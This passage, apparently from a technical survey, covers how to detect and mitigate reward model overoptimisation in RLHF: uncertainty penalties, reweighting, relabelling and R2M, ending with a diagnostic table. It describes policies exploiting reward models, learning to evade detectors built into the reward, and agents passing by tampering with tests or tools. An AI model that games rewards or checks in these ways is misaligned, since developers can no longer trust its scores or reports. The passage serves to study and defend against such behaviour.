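They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard has a wide range of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Choosing the best of 512 answers moves the policy by at most 5.2 nats.

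| Test | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the damage on GSM8K and some of it elsewhere. But the last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical response, which worked better on two of the three tests than combining the score with typicality. On those two tests, using the reward model did harm at n = 512, and a developer would have done better to replace it than to correct it.

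Accuracy also depends on the penalty's weight. On GSM8K at n = 512, it was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. Accuracy reached only 74.9% at best when the penalty was based on predicting a random network's output, as in earlier work on exploration, instead of the reward model's internal state. The prediction error measures novelty and is not a proven limit on the reward model's error, so the formal guarantee does not apply to it, and developers have to tune the weight on problems with known answers.

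Yu and colleagues compare their approach with one by Huang and colleagues (2025), which limits how far the distribution of selected responses can move from the policy's own distribution. Huang and colleagues' method has strong theoretical guarantees, and its results do not get worse as n grows. But Yu and colleagues say it is too conservative in practice and struggles to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They say this is because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. This criticism partly applies to their own penalty, which also measures how unusual a response is.

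### When the unfamiliar response is better

The main objection to pessimism is that it penalises unfamiliar behaviour even when that behaviour is better. Suppose an ordinary response scores 3.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a better response of a new kind scores 4 with an uncertainty of 0.8. With $b = 1$, their lower bounds are 3.4 and 3.2, so pessimism picks the ordinary response. A policy trained this way may never produce enough responses of the new kind for anyone to notice that they are better.

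Rashidinejad and Tian show that sparse data can do harm even without a penalty. They construct cases in which the starting policy is already the best available but the comparisons rarely include its good responses. A good response can then lose its few comparisons by chance, so with rewards between 0 and 1, several standard methods have at least about a 10% chance of lowering the policy's true reward by more than 0.1. Ordinary pessimism does not solve this, because it is only guaranteed to match the best policy that the data cover, which may be worse than the starting policy.

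Their remedy adjusts the preference labels during training so that untrustworthy comparisons have less and less effect. This keeps the policy closer to its starting point where the evidence is weak. Across several settings, combining this remedy with POWER beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks measure the overall quality of general instruction following, not how many good but unfamiliar responses survive.

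A developer can also penalise only extreme uncertainty:

$$r(x,y) - b\,\max\big(0,\; u(x,y) - u_0\big)$$

If the threshold $u_0$ is 1, the better response above keeps its score of 4 and ranks above the ordinary one. An exploit with a score of 6 and an uncertainty of 4 drops to 3 and ranks below both. The formal guarantee no longer holds, because errors below the threshold are not penalised, but the policy can improve in small steps. The developer can raise the threshold if reviews show that the newly permitted responses are good.

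The more direct option is to collect more labels for the uncertain cases. In the two-feature example for the Bayesian head, a response with embedding (0, 3) had an uncertainty of 2.12. Ten more comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in the second feature would reduce this to 0.87, while ten more in the well-covered first feature would leave it unchanged. The added labels for the second feature shrink the penalty, so a good response regains its reward.

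These labels should usually come from more than one person. When one response is a point worse than the other, a single labeller prefers it 27% of the time, and a majority of five independent labellers prefers it 12% of the time. Reserving some labels for randomly chosen cases is also wise, because choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than random choice in Gleave and Irving's experiment.

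### Discounting uncertain rewards in control tasks

Instead of subtracting a penalty, Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is an action's average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among five estimates of that value and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated annotators. The five estimates predict the total future reward of an action. The ensemble is therefore over value functions, not over reward models, and its disagreement also reflects what the agent has yet to learn about its environment.

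In a small grid world, the agent could reach a goal worth 10 points or enter a trap that gave 4 points but was bad according to the true reward. Standard Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error, entered the trap 16.2 times per episode by the end of training. The discount cut this almost to zero. Visits fell only to 4 when the discount used just the value functions' disagreement, and to 9 when it used just the annotators'. An agent that measured both kinds of disagreement but didn't apply the discount still made 13.5 visits, so most of the reduction came from the discount.

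The setting strongly favours the method because one of the simulated annotators gives erratic rewards specifically in the trap states, so annotator disagreement marks the traps by construction. Real annotators may instead agree on a false high score, which disagreement would not reveal.

The discounted agent's true return also stayed negative, at −4.0 compared with −19.8 for standard Q-learning, which suggests that it learned to avoid the trap but not to reach the goal reliably. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but the same table gives returns of 9.1 and −4.0, which are 13.1 apart. Another table gives 10 trap visits for the method on the largest grid over the final 100 episodes, while a third gives 274. Both show a large relative reduction, but the exact figures are unreliable.

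In tests on two simulated walking robots, the discounted agents stayed near a reference return while others exceeded it. Singha interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator. None of these tests involved a language model. Division also has the wrong effect when values are negative, because it makes uncertain actions more attractive. For example, dividing a value of −4 by 2 raises it to −2.

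### Reweighting the old comparisons

Penalties leave the reward model's errors in place. A developer can instead retrain it for the responses that the policy now writes. Ackermann and colleagues do this without new labels by importance weighting, which gives more weight to the old comparisons that the current policy would be more likely to produce:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model for 100,000 samples.
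2. For each old comparison, multiply the coverage ratios $\pi/\pi_0$ of its two responses to get its weight.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, multiplying each one's loss by its weight.
4. Measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting one, since the new reward model should be accurate near the current policy.
5. Reset the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, along with the optimiser's stored state, and continue training the policy.

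The weighted loss leads to the best reward model for the current policy when data is unlimited, but with limited data, a few comparisons can dominate the loss. If one comparison in 1,000 has a weight of 10,000 and the others have a weight of 1, the dataset is about as informative as 1.2 equally weighted comparisons.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights. In all their language model experiments, they cap each weight at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001, so the largest possible weight is 1.002. A pair of responses that the current policy is $e^{50}$ times less likely to write gets a weight of 0.95 instead of the exact weight of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Flattening the weights solves the variance problem but removes almost all of the correction.

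The method still produced better policies. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold reward model scored PPO's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and those from three rounds of the new method 73.6% of the time, averaged over three runs. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a different training algorithm, the new method raised this win rate from 64.9% to 79.8%. On short chatbot questions, it gained only 3 to 4 points. When GPT-4.1 nano did both the labelling and the judging, the summarisation win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

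A test with a single run of each version shows where the improvement came from.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets in the training algorithm | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference, same reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference, with no change to the reward model, accounts for about two thirds of the 12-point gain. Weakening the KL penalty also helped PPO, but not as much as the full method. The ablation does not include a reward model retrained with equal weights. Because the weights are nearly equal, some of the remaining gain may come from using a newly trained reward model with different random errors.

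Retraining takes fairly little extra time. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight graphics processors, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. However, a developer needs the starting policy's probabilities for every compared response, which rules out many public preference datasets. Reweighting also can't supply evidence about responses missing from the comparisons.

### Labelling the current policy's responses

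Fresh labels can supply that evidence. Ackermann and colleagues avoid them because they are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer should make each round count:

1. Sample responses from the current policy. Include flagged cases, the highest scores and a random selection.
2. Have people compare each one with a response from the starting policy or another response from the current policy, without revealing the scores.
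3. Set aside a random part of the new comparisons for testing.
4. Retrain the reward model on the old comparisons and the rest of the new ones.
5. Test the old and new reward models on the held-out part, and switch only if the new one is better.
6. Rescale the new scores and recalculate any thresholds for flags, because the new model has its own zero and its own spread.

The random selection prevents the reward model from learning only about strange cases. With 400 held-out comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 points, so a decline is easy to miss with a smaller test set. Keeping the old comparisons also matters because a policy trained against the new model may return to behaviour they covered.

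*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that gains levelled off after about three rounds. A developer who can afford 10,000 labels would therefore probably do better to spread them over three or four rounds than to use them all before training or split them into twenty small batches.

### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* updates the reward model at every training step, also without new labels. Its method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy's network computes as it processes a response. The researchers found that hidden states were more similar between responses with the same preference label than between responses with different labels.

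An added attention layer combines information from these states with the reward model's own embedding. At first the score depends entirely on the original embedding, and the policy's hidden states gain influence as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M trains the attention layer and the head on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating them as the winner and loser of a comparison. An extra term in the loss widens the differences between scores within a group. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, which keeps the added computation small.

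For an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. For a smaller policy on Reddit summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Updating only the head, without the hidden states, reached 31.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the result to 25.4%, so the states seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

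These results do not show that R2M corrects exploits. R2M builds its training pairs from its own scores, so if an exploit scores 6 and an honest response scores 1, it labels the exploit as the winner and trains the reward model to widen the gap. This training can improve a reward model that is mostly right, but it will also reinforce a confident mistake. The accuracy test used ordinary preference data, where such mistakes are rare. A developer could reduce the risk by leaving flagged responses out of the pairs or having people label some of them.

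### When a detector becomes a training target

R2M also lets the policy influence its score through its hidden states as well as its text. A similar problem arises whenever a developer puts a detector into the reward, whether it is an uncertainty penalty, a novelty score or an auditor. The policy can then score higher by writing better responses or by writing exploits that the detector misses, and training reinforces both.

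A falling flag rate is ambiguous. Suppose the share of flagged responses drops from 5% to 1% after a developer adds a penalty for flagged responses to the reward. If reviews of randomly sampled responses show that exploits have also fallen, from 4% to 1%, the penalty is working. If exploits are still at 4%, the policy has learned to avoid the detector.

As with ensembles, developers should keep at least one independent detector out of the reward. They should also avoid retraining the main detector on every case the held-out one finds, because the two will gradually come to miss the same exploits. Using the held-out detector to choose among 20 checkpoints creates some selection for exploits it misses, but much less than thousands of training steps against it would.

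### From symptom to first action

The developer should first limit the damage while finding out what is wrong. When quality is falling, that usually means pausing optimization. Gold-reward curves are fairly flat near their peak, so stopping slightly early sacrifices little gold reward.

| Symptom | First action | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One response scores far above the others for its prompt | Drop it from the update | Review it, and restore it if it is good |
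| A small group of responses has very high uncertainty or novelty | Penalise only the extreme cases | Label the group against ordinary responses |
| Responses grow steadily longer or more flattering, with low uncertainty | Collect comparisons that vary this trait and keep the content the same | Retrain the reward model, since an uncertainty penalty will not help |
| The same exploit appears in many responses | Pause and return to a checkpoint from before it spread | Add labelled examples and retrain |
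| The reward model's accuracy falls on the current policy's responses | Label a fresh sample | Retrain, or reweight the old comparisons if there is no money for labels |
| The proxy score rises while an independent judge's score falls | Stop, and keep the checkpoint where the judge's score peaked | Have people confirm the choice |
| Best-of-n results get worse as n grows | Reduce n | Test a penalty or a different reward model |
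| An agent passes by tampering with tests or tools | Count the attempt as a failure and repair the environment | Search other attempts at the same task |
| Flags become rarer but random reviews find as many exploits | Remove the detector from the reward | Test a detector that the policy has not trained against |
| Reviewers find that most flagged responses are good | Raise the threshold | Add the good responses to the training comparisons |
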